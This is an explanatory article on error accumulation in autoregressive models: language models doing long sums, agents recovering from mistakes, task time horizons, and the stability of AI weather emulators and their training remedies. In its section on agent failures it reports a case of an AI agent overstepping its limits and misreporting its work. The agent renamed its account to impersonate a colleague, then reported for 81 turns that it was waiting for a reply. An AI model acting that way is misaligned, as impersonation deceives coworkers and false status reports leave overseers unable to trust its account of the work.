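Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, half of the runs would have lasted 69 turns without a mistake. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs got longer, either because the context was longer or because it contained more mistakes.

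Sinha and colleagues separated these two causes by filling the earlier turns with artificial answers, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from length, so any further decline when more of them were wrong had to come from the errors.

Accuracy fell less with length in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But even the largest models made more mistakes when their history contained more of them, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

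Their explanation differs from the usual account of exposure bias, in which a model fails because its history is unfamiliar. A document with many arithmetic mistakes probably has a careless author, so the next sum is likely to be wrong too. A model that predicts text well should therefore predict another mistake, which may be why making the model larger doesn't help. The model's prediction after such a history could even match real text exactly, and measures that compare the two would then show no exposure bias, although the answer was wrong.

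Self-conditioning also can't explain why so few runs went 15 turns without an error, because the chance of an error-free run depends only on accuracy when every earlier answer was correct. Self-conditioning affects how bad a run becomes after its first mistake, which matters if later turns have value of their own or if the model might otherwise have recovered.

### Thinking before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared in thinking models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Thinking versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history was entirely right or entirely wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task more than plausible continuation. They also note that the models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers.

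The second observation makes this a favorable case. The words from all the previous turns, which the user supplied, are still in the context, so a model can recalculate the total without relying on anything it wrote. A model writing an essay or a computer program has no such independent record to go back to.

Other remedies worked less well:

- Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.
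- Asking models to check their previous total helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy then fell more sharply. It did little for the thinking models, which sometimes made mistakes in the check itself.
- Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a good deal. This suits a running sum, where only the last total matters, but not tasks that depend on something from much earlier.
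- Taking a majority vote among many short answers brought only a small gain.

Thinking also let models do much more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tested in this way failed beyond six words. These were the results for thinking models available in 2025:

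| Model | Words added correctly in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If every slip had been permanent and equally likely at each step, GPT-5 would have needed an error rate of about 1 in 9,750, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1 in 540. But the models may have corrected some slips while reasoning, which the final answer would not show.

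A thinking model conditions its answer on far more of its own text, yet it answers correctly much more often. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every extra token brings a model closer to failure. The extra tokens break the problem into easier steps, which helps more than the added chances of error hurt.

### Later tests of long, simple tasks

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tracked different kinds of mistakes separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers, and report whether the code had appeared before.

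The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps without intervention. Serval then changed one of the model's earlier counter values to 10 more than the true one. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and never returned to the right one. It made no new errors after the one it inherited, so the scoring used for the running sum would count every later step as correct, because each number was one higher than the last.

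Such an error is easy to repair by stating the last valid count in each new message. All 20 runs given this correction returned to the correct value within two steps. In a separate test, irrelevant text before every record eventually disrupted the counter, and a single reminder after the first mistake did not reliably repair it. The reminder had no visible effect in 5 of 15 runs. Another 8 runs recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of them later went wrong again.

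The model became less reliable at recognizing repeated codes over time. The chance of a first mistake of this kind rose from about 0.2 percent per step before step 200 to 1.1 percent after it. It also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, though this comparison is based on only a few errors. Self-conditioning can't explain that rise. Some of the later steps were harder, because only later steps could require the model to remember a code from 150 or 300 records earlier.

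*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) studied how accuracy falls with length on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and reversing a list. They ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with thinking enabled. Assuming a constant, independent chance of error at each token did not fit the results well.

In their theory, small inaccuracies in a transformer's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use, add up as the context grows. The model chooses a wrong token only when the combined inaccuracy crosses a threshold. One parameter, $r$, measures the noise, and another, $q$, is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. For $q=2$, the accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

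$$a(c)=1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{r\,c^2}\Big).$$

The table compares this formula, with $r=0.0001$, with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Constant error rate (%) | Threshold formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89 | 100 |
| 50 | 80 | 98 |
| 100 | 63 | 63 |
| 200 | 40 | 22 |
| 400 | 16 | 6 |

Under the threshold formula, performance is almost perfect up to a certain length and then falls steeply. The fall can look like a sudden collapse of reasoning, and some earlier researchers described it that way. It is not exposure bias, because the noise would build up even after a perfectly correct history. The formula failed completely on one task, and a version in which the noise grows more slowly fits about as well, so there is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its cause.

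### How often agents recover

Agents are language models that carry out tasks by using software. In their history, their own reasoning and actions alternate with output they did not write, such as web pages and error messages. This output can reveal a mistake, so agents should recover more easily than a model that receives only its own text.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent runs. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52 percent, without outside help. The table is calculated from the paper's counts and covers tasks in browsers and desktop programs.

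| Model | Errors per run | Share repaired (%) | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9 | 46 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 66 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.8 | 61 | 0.31 |

Between the two Claude models, released in the same year, errors per run roughly halved and the share repaired rose by 20 percentage points. Together these changes cut unrepaired errors by two-thirds. On a separate set of web tasks, GPT-5 recovered from only 33 percent of its errors, but the records of those runs had no screenshots, which makes recoveries harder to confirm.

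The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but almost half of all errors remained at the end of the run. Agents seem to make two kinds of error, those they notice almost at once and those they may never notice. A model with a fixed chance of repair at each step does not fit these results well.

Earlier mistakes did not always make later ones harder to fix. After an agent had recovered from an error, it recovered from 76 percent of later errors of the same type and 48 percent of other later errors. Duan and colleagues suggest that the first repair gives the agent a solution to reuse. Some types of error may also be easy to repair every time. Either way, these histories included corrections of earlier mistakes, unlike those in the running-sum experiment.

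Recovering from only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60 percent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18 percent when they recovered from some, and 21 percent when they recovered from none. Part of the difference is probably that full recovery is more common on easier tasks, but one remaining error is often enough to make the agent fail.

Smaller models recover much less often. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later corrected about 19 percent of its faulty steps on two tests of tool use. It recovered from all its errors in 14 percent of the runs that contained any.

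To study what happens when recovery fails, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and its visible consequence appeared much later. In 72 percent of the runs, information in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on that information.

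In a simulated company, one agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, and each report was consistent with the one before.

Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their percentages do not measure how often agents recover in general. The failures do show that output from the environment is not enough for an agent to recover; the agent also has to treat that output as evidence against something it already believes.

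### The length of tasks that models complete

The broadest evidence on whether errors must accumulate comes from testing models on whole tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures how long skilled people take to do the same work. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The agents usually finish faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

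GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models precisely, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published a new assessment based on a set of tasks that includes much longer ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

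The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human working times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in human working time also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

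The increase from GPT-5's horizon to a 40-hour week is about 17-fold. If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, that rate must have fallen by the same factor. Models could achieve this by making fewer errors or repairing more of them. METR scores only the result, so its measure does not distinguish between the two. In either case, errors have not set a fixed limit on the length of tasks that autoregressive models can complete.

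GPT-5's results also suggest that random slips were not the main cause of failure. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If independent slips at a constant rate had caused the failures, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only about 3 to 7 percent of these tasks, but they did on about two-thirds. Most failures must have depended more on the particular task than on its length. For example, an agent might lack a necessary skill, or make the same early mistake every time and never discover it.

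A program can check the results of METR's software tasks, and an agent can often run similar checks as it works. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks may require abilities that the models lack. But they also offer few signs that something has gone wrong, so an early mistake is more likely to go uncorrected.

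## Why a model accurate over one step can fail over many

In the earlier example of cooling air, each step slightly shrank the error carried over from the step before. If a model instead enlarges that error at each step, a tiny one-step error can ruin a long forecast.

### The error recursion

Suppose the true system follows $x(t+1)=F(x(t))$. A model $f$ starts from the same state and produces the rollout $\hat x(t)$, with error $e(t)=\hat x(t)-x(t)$. Adding and subtracting $f(x(t))$ splits the next error into two parts:

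$$e(t+1)=\underbrace{f(x(t)+e(t))-f(x(t))}_{\text{inherited error}}+\underbrace{f(x(t))-F(x(t))}_{\text{fresh error }\delta(t)}\;\approx\;J\,e(t)+\delta(t)$$

$J$ is the model's Jacobian, which gives how much each output changes for a small change in each input. If the state is a single number, $J$ is the slope of $f$. The approximation holds while the error is small. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary training and validation control only $\delta$, and that researchers rarely examine $J$.

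If every step multiplies the existing error by $a$ and adds the same new error $\delta$, the total error after $k$ steps is $\delta\,(a^k-1)/(a-1)$, or $k\delta$ when $a=1$. The table gives this total as a multiple of the one-step error $\delta$.

| Factor per step ($a$) | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 9 | 43 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.02 | 11 | 312 | 20 billion |

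At each step, the model adds a small new error and multiplies the existing error by some factor. If that factor is below 1, the total error levels off. If it is 1, the error grows in proportion to the number of steps, and if it is above 1, the error grows exponentially until it is too large for this approximation to hold. A ten-step test would barely distinguish three models whose factors are just below 1, exactly 1 and just above 1.

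In one example, the true system multiplies its state by 0.99 at each step and the model multiplies it by 1.02, so the one-step error is 3 percent of the state. Starting from 1, the true value after 20 steps is 0.82 and the forecast is 1.49. After 100 steps, they are 0.37 and 7.2. The model amplifies disturbances that the real system damps. A model that multiplied by 0.96 would have a one-step error of the same size, but its forecast would decay toward zero and its error would never exceed 0.48.

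The 1.02 model's error, relative to the size of the state, is no larger on its own predicted states than on true ones. Its rollout still fails, so errors can compound even when unfamiliar inputs don't make the model less accurate.

Real states contain many numbers, and $J$ may shrink errors in most directions while stretching them in a few. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it multiplies errors in certain directions. If $J$ stays roughly constant, the largest eigenvalue determines the long-run growth, although errors can grow for a while even when every eigenvalue is below 1.

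Ainslie and colleagues trained 29 emulators, networks that replace a numerical simulation, on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard one-dimensional test case. Two of them output the next state directly. Their largest eigenvalues were about 1.05 and 1.06, and their forecasts lost all resemblance to the truth within tens to hundreds of steps. The other 27 predicted a rate of change and added a small multiple of it to the current state. Their eigenvalues were close to 1, and their errors at first grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

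An eigenvalue near 1 does not prove that a model is good. Ainslie and colleagues note that the second design produces such eigenvalues even if the network has learned the wrong dynamics. The predictions of one such model no longer matched the true state by about step 10,000, because the new errors it made at each step were larger and accumulated.

### Growth that belongs to the system

In a chaotic system, even a perfect model eventually loses track of the true path unless it starts from exactly the right state. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast this happens. If $\varepsilon(0)$ is a tiny change to the starting state and $\varepsilon(t)$ is the resulting difference at time $t$, the exponent is

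$$\lambda=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\ln\frac{\|\varepsilon(t)\|}{\|\varepsilon(0)\|}.$$

A system has one Lyapunov exponent for each independent direction, and the largest, $\lambda$, usually determines how fast a small error grows. *Flipped Classroom* (Teutsch and Mäder, 2022) calls a deterministic system chaotic if at least one exponent is positive and the system never settles into a repeating pattern. The Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

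In *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) measured Lyapunov times of 11 to 123 emulator steps for four chaotic equations, including 57 steps for their version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. At 57 steps, even a perfect model that started with an error of 0.1 percent of the normal variation would reach an error of 50 percent after about 355 steps. Starting with an error ten times smaller would add only about 130 steps.

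One of their emulators of this equation had an error of 0.4 percent after one step and more than 50 percent within four steps. If its errors had grown only at the system's own rate, reaching 50 percent would have taken roughly 65 steps, so the model itself must have caused most of the growth.

Bangera and Gupta separate the two sources by calculating how large a model's one-step errors would have become under the true system's Jacobian. The amplification ratio is the actual rollout error divided by this hypothetical error. In the example with 0.99 and 1.02, the actual error after 100 steps is 6.88 and the hypothetical error is 1.11, so the ratio is 6.2.

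For small emulators of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the median ratio after one Lyapunov time ranged from 0.93 for one architecture to 33 for another. A ratio near 1 means that only smaller one-step errors would help. Consistent with this, extra training to correct the Jacobian reduced the error by more than 10 percent in all 20 models with a ratio of at least 4, but in only 1 of 34 with a ratio of 1.25 or less. The method needs a differentiable simulator, and Bangera and Gupta have so far tested it only on small networks and one-dimensional equations.

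An emulator that reproduces the dynamics of a chaotic system must amplify errors by at least $e^{\lambda\Delta t}$ in each step of length $\Delta t$. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) concludes that this bound applies to any emulator of such a system, but a model that leaves out some of the dynamics can amplify errors less. In the extreme case, a model that always forecast the average state would not amplify them at all.

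Weather models seem to benefit from a milder version of this. In air and water, small disturbances grow fastest at small scales and then spread to larger ones. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) quotes the original proposal that some flows therefore cannot be predicted beyond a certain time, however good the measurements. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models are chaotic but lack this effect.

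The finding also held in Lorenz 96, a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at coarse time steps, had a Lyapunov exponent about 8 times smaller than the real system's. Its forecasts were about 7 times as accurate as those of a network trained on everything. The first network apparently learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapid error growth, although leaving out part of the state can cause trouble, as Green and colleagues showed.

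Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model with versions for different time steps. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. This comparison is less clear, because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and adds a new error at each one.

### Settling into the wrong climate

Once chaos has separated a forecast from the actual weather, comparing them day by day is a poor test of the model. Researchers can still compare long-run statistics, such as averages, variability, the seasonal cycle and the frequency of extremes, which a good model could get right even if it were wrong about the weather on nearly every date.

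A stable model can also simulate the wrong climate. Suppose a model multiplies its existing error by $J=0.99$ at each step but also adds a warm bias of $\delta=0.01$ °C. Its error levels off at $\delta/(1-J)=1$ °C, so most of a long simulation is about a degree too warm.

Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, ran several weather models for ten simulated years. FourCastNet, GraphCast and the 1-hour version of Pangu-Weather became unstable. FourCastNetv2 and the 6-hour and 24-hour versions of Pangu-Weather remained stable and could produce realistic individual weather maps, but their ten-year averages were wrong. For example, Pangu-Weather produced strong average winds high above the equator, where the observed average is close to zero.

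Comparing a model's Lyapunov exponents with those of the true system is another way to test whether the model has learned the right dynamics. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) reports that models trained in the ordinary way often get these exponents wrong when the training data are noisy. A model whose exponents are too small can still forecast well, as the Lorenz 96 experiment shows, so the model with the best short-range accuracy may not have the most accurate exponents.

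### Why the loss barely registers small-scale errors

A weather map can be written as a sum of waves, with long waves for large patterns and short ones for fine detail. For the same percentage error in amplitude, a wave adds to the squared error in proportion to its power. In the simplified two-layer atmosphere used by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the strongest waves have about a million times the power of the weakest, so leaving out one of the weakest waves adds no more to the squared error than getting the amplitude of one of the strongest wrong by 0.1 percent.

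Training adds to the problem. Let $k$ be the wavenumber, which is higher for shorter waves. In a simple network with one hidden layer, the gradient that comes from errors at wavenumber $k$ is roughly proportional to

$$A(k)\,e^{-\pi |k|/(2|w|)},$$

where $A(k)$ is the size of the remaining error and $w$ is one of the network's weights. Early in training, the large errors in the long waves drive learning. Once the network fits those waves, both factors are small for the short ones, and learning nearly stops. Researchers call this tendency spectral bias.

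Errors in short waves do not stay there. Equations for fluids multiply the flow by its own rate of change across space, and multiplying two short waves produces a long one:

$$\sin(40x)\,\sin(41x)=\tfrac12\big[\cos x-\cos 81x\big]$$

A model that gets waves 40 and 41 wrong will therefore soon get wave 1 wrong too.

Lippe, Veeling and colleagues, in *PDE-Refiner*, found this weakness in networks trained on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. A network trained on squared error was accurate only for a band of strong, long waves. Improving its predictions of the weak waves kept its forecasts close to the true solution about 30 percent longer.

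Chattopadhyay and colleagues call spectral bias the universal cause of instability in models of turbulent flow, but their results only partly support this. In the two-layer atmosphere, penalizing small-scale errors gave the network the right amount of fine detail after one step, but its rollout errors then grew faster than without the penalty. When they added a better integrator (the method of stepping forward in time), the rollout still failed within about 60 days. It remained stable for 300,000 simulated days only when they also corrected the fine detail every two days during the run. They also say that GraphCast's instability may have another cause.

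### How long weather models last

Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, ran eight AI weather models for two simulated years and recorded when each showed three kinds of failure. The first, blow-up, begins when the highest or lowest value on the globe starts to grow exponentially. The second, losing the seasons, occurs when a model departs too far from the normal conditions for the date. The third is too much energy in patterns smaller than 400 km. They compared the models with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. The table gives the number of days before each failure appeared in air temperature near the ground, with a dash if it did not appear.

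| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasons | Excess small-scale energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – | – |
| SFNO | – | – | – |
| DLESyM | – | – | – |
| Pangu-Weather | – | 126 | – |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

Each measure misses failures that another reveals. Pangu-Weather never blew up, but it settled into a state that hardly changed, probably because it receives no information about the date. FuXi's temperatures blew up after 5 days, while its large-scale averages still followed the seasons for months. In GraphCast, excess small-scale energy appeared almost a year before blow-up, so it can serve as an early warning.

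The results also depend on the variable. In AIFS, the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level became unstable after 21 days, while the temperature at that level remained stable for the full two years. SFNO passed nearly every test, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found wrong ten-year averages near the poles in FourCastNetv2, which uses the same architecture.

The stable models can recover from very unfamiliar inputs. When Lehmann and colleagues added strong random noise to the starting state, Aurora and SFNO removed it and went on to predict realistic weather. Aurora even reached realistic weather when it started from a picture of a cat. These models damp errors that look nothing like weather, whereas in GraphCast the difference caused by the noise grew exponentially.

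One-step accuracy did not predict these differences well. Lehmann and colleagues retrained small versions of Aurora and SFNO without skip connections, which carry information past some of the network's layers. The one-step loss rose by only about 11 percent for Aurora and 5 percent for SFNO, but their predicted temperatures near the ground stopped following the seasons after 8 and 78 days, respectively. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) therefore recommends including long rollouts when choosing between climate models.

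Coarser training data may help with long runs. Among four small versions of Aurora, the one with the coarsest grid and 24-hour steps had the most accurate seasonal cycle. This seems to conflict with the idea that neglected small scales cause instability. One possible explanation is that errors in badly produced fine detail keep spreading to larger scales, and a model without fine detail avoids this source of error.

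Several models designed for climate have run much longer. According to Lehmann and colleagues, ACE2 has completed runs of up to 1,000 years. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) reports a 1,000-year run by DLESyM with almost no global drift. But NeuralGCM, which combines a physical model with neural networks, stayed stable for 40 years from only 22 of 37 starting states.

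Some long simulations also receive outside data as they run, such as historical sea-surface temperatures. Chattopadhyay and colleagues credit this kind of input with helping to keep an earlier version of ACE2 stable. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models' simulations of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, all using historical sea-surface temperatures. The AI models' average climates were usually closer to ERA5 than that of a conventional physics-based model, though the AI models had the advantage of having trained on ERA5. Most of them still underestimated long-term trends to some degree, even for the years in their training data.

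## Remedies for forecasting models

Most remedies try to keep errors from growing over a rollout by training the model on inputs slightly off the recorded trajectories. These inputs are either true states with random noise added or states the model has predicted.

### Noise added to the inputs

The method that takes the least computation adds small random noise to each input state and leaves the target unchanged, so the model learns to return from a slightly wrong state to the true trajectory. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026) lists several learned simulators from 2020 to 2022 trained this way.

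A linear example shows why noise helps and what it costs. Suppose that along some direction the true states vary with variance $s^2$, the real system multiplies them by $a$ at each step, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. With enough data, least squares learns the factor

$$\frac{a\,s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

In directions where the true states never vary, $s^2$ and the learned factor are both zero, so the model removes any error there in one step. Without noise, the data would not determine this factor. In directions where the states vary, the model damps them slightly too much. If the noise is a tenth as large as the natural variation, a true factor of 1 becomes 0.99, and a pattern that should last forever shrinks to 37 percent of its size in 100 steps.

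The size of the noise matters. Koesdwiady and Karray (2018), in *New Results on Multi-Step Traffic Flow Prediction*, warn that badly chosen noise can make forecasts much worse. Random noise may also look nothing like a model's actual errors, such as predicting a storm with the right shape but 50 km too far east.

### Data as Demonstrator

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, used the model's own errors instead. Their method, Data as Demonstrator (DaD), adapts DAgger to forecasting:

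1. Train a model on recorded pairs of successive states, $(x_t, x_{t+1})$.
2. Run the model from the start of each recorded trajectory to get predicted states $\hat x_t$.
3. Pair each predicted state with the true state at the next time, $(\hat x_t, x_{t+1})$.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the model with the lowest error on validation trajectories.

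DAgger asks an expert what should follow $\hat x_t$. For a physical system, this would mean starting an experiment from the predicted state, which may be expensive or impossible. Venkatraman (2017) gives the example of a pendulum on a string of fixed length. The weight stays on a circle, but a model may predict a position off the circle, and no experiment can start there.

DaD uses the recorded next state in place of the one that would actually follow the model's prediction, so a training pair can correct the model's forecast but be false about the real system. In the example of cooling air, the model forecast 19.20 °C for the first hour, and the true temperature an hour later was 18.10 °C, so DaD would add a training pair in which 19.20 leads to 18.10. Real air at 19.20 °C would cool only to 18.28 °C, so the pair trains the model to predict cooling by 12 percent of the difference from 10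 °C instead of the correct 10 percent. If the records also include air that really was at 19.20 °C, the two targets conflict.

DaD's error bound accounts for such conflicts. For linear and kernel regression, Venkatraman proves that after enough rounds, one of the models has a total error over $T$ steps of order $T\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the best single model on the states from all the rounds. If the corrections contradict one another, no model fits them well, so $\varepsilon$ is large and the bound is weak. The proof also assumes new trajectories in every round, but in practice the algorithm reuses the same ones. Venkatraman adds that long rollouts may require discarding predicted states that are too far from the truth, because their large corrections can outweigh the small ones.

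Because DaD only changes the training data, it works with any learning method, including those without gradients. In Venkatraman's tests, rollouts lasted 16 to 30 steps. With a form of kernel regression, DaD reduced the rollout error by 57 percent for a pole balanced on a cart, 43 percent for a simulated helicopter and 3 percent for video of a wind farm. With random forests, which average many decision trees, it reduced the error by 76 percent for video of waves on a beach but only 0.3 percent for the helicopter.

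A slot-car test shows how DaD affects error growth. In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues fitted a linear model to a car's position on its track, measured from 0 to 1. The standard one-step method gave a largest eigenvalue of 1.0122, enough to multiply an error by 38 over 300 steps. DaD lowered the eigenvalue to 0.9986. The forecast error fell only from 0.0125 to 0.0120 at 50 steps, but from 0.541 to 0.029 at 300 steps. On a second recording, where the standard method did not fail in this way, the error at 300 steps fell only from 0.0087 to 0.0079.

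A single correction may not suit every stage of a forecast. When Koesdwiady and Karray forecast road traffic eight steps ahead, DaD lowered the average error, but by the eighth step its squared error was higher than the plain one-step model's. They then gave the network the number of steps it had already forecast, so it could make different predictions from the same traffic level early and late in a rollout. This version kept its advantage through the eighth step. The step number serves a similar purpose to the provenance tags that Green and colleagues tested with mixed results.

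### The pushforward trick

In DaD, corrections for mistakes that the model no longer makes stay in the training data. The pushforward trick, which Brandstetter and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this by generating new predicted states at every update. The current network runs forward for a few steps, and the training program treats the resulting state as a fixed input and trains only the final step. *FluxNet* (2026), which models physical quantities that flow between neighboring cells of a grid, combines this with ordinary one-step training:

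$$L=\|\hat u^1-u^1\|^2+\|\hat u^P-u^P\|^2,\qquad \hat u^{p+1}=f\big(\mathrm{sg}(\hat u^{p})\big)$$

Here $u^p$ is the true state after $p$ steps, $\hat u^p$ is the predicted one, and $\mathrm{sg}$ stops gradients from passing through its argument. FluxNet's full loss also has a term specific to its architecture. The second term above trains the network on the pair $(\hat u^{P-1},u^P)$, the same kind of pair that DaD collects.

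The overhead is small. The program must run the network $P$ times, but it needs to store only one step's intermediate results at a time to compute gradients. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) follows the original method and runs forward two steps. *VeinCast* (2026), a weather model, applies a loss at every step of rollouts up to four steps long but also blocks the gradient between steps, which reduces memory use and makes training more stable.

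As in scheduled sampling, the network gets no signal to avoid producing a bad state. In a linear model of a single number, the blocked gradient from step $k$ has the same direction as the full gradient but is only $1/k$ as large. In a large network, the two gradients can point in different directions, because the error at step $k$ may be easiest to prevent several steps earlier.

### Unrolled training

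Unrolled training lets the gradient pass through the whole rollout. Starting from a true state $x_t$, the model predicts $K$ steps using its own outputs, and training minimizes

$$L_K=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\hat x_{t+k}-x_{t+k}\|^2.$$

In the earlier example with a true factor of 0.99, the models that multiply by 1.02 and by 0.96 have the same one-step loss. After ten steps, the squared error of the 1.02 model is 110 times its one-step value and 1.7 times that of the 0.96 model. Training on ten steps therefore penalizes errors in the growth factor much more heavily than training on one step, especially when they make the model unstable.

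Lee, Menne and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Neural Surrogate Architectures for Autoregressive Prediction*, tested training rollouts of length $K=1$, 5 and 10 on four types of network. The networks predicted the concentrations and voltages inside a lithium-ion battery at one-second intervals, and each test rollout lasted 300 seconds. Longer training rollouts reduced error accumulation in every type. Going from $K=1$ to $K=10$ reduced ResNet's final error by 70 percent. U-Net and FNO diverged when trained with $K=1$. With $K=10$, U-Net was the most accurate of the four, with an average final error of about 3 percent of each variable's range.

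Lee and colleagues chose $K=10$ to balance stability and computation. It was the largest value they tried, so a longer rollout might have done better. During training they added noise of 1.5 percent of each variable's range to the inputs, but this apparently was not enough to keep the U-Net and FNO stable at $K=1$.

Training on ten steps was enough to stabilize rollouts 30 times as long. This is plausible for a battery, where diffusion smooths out many disturbances, but it may not hold for a system that amplifies them.

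The main drawback of unrolled training is its memory use, because computing the gradient requires the intermediate results of all $K$ steps. For diffusion models, computation is also a problem. Each forecast step already takes many denoising steps, so *Bias-Constrained Diffusion Schedules for PDE Emulations* (2026) describes even the pushforward trick as impractical for them.

### GraphCast and the problem of blurring

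Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast made long training rollouts well known. According to *GraphCast* (2022), its training began with 300,000 updates on single six-hour steps. Another 11,000 updates, at a learning rate far below the earlier peak, used rollouts that grew from 2 to 12 steps, or three days, adding one step every 1,000 updates. These rollouts account for about a fifth of all forecast steps in training.

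A 12-step rollout barely fit in memory. Each of 32 processors handled one rollout at a time, stored numbers at reduced precision, and recomputed some intermediate results instead of keeping them. The whole training took about four weeks. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) later saved time by training on rollouts of 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 12 steps, skipping the lengths in between. Skipping lengths works if the model already forecasts reasonably well beyond the length it has trained on.

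Training on long rollouts with a squared-error loss also blurs the forecast. Suppose a storm will be over either Ireland or Denmark in three days, with equal probability. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, a weak storm in both places, although this will never happen. The storm's position six hours ahead is nearly certain, so a loss on a single six-hour step causes little blurring. A three-day loss rewards the model for removing every detail it cannot predict three days ahead.

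*A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) tested unrolled training by fine-tuning SFNO on rollouts of up to three days. Longer rollouts improved accuracy by reducing the variance of the forecast, much as averaging many forecasts would. Part of the measured gain from unrolled training may therefore come from smoother maps rather than better handling of the model's own errors.

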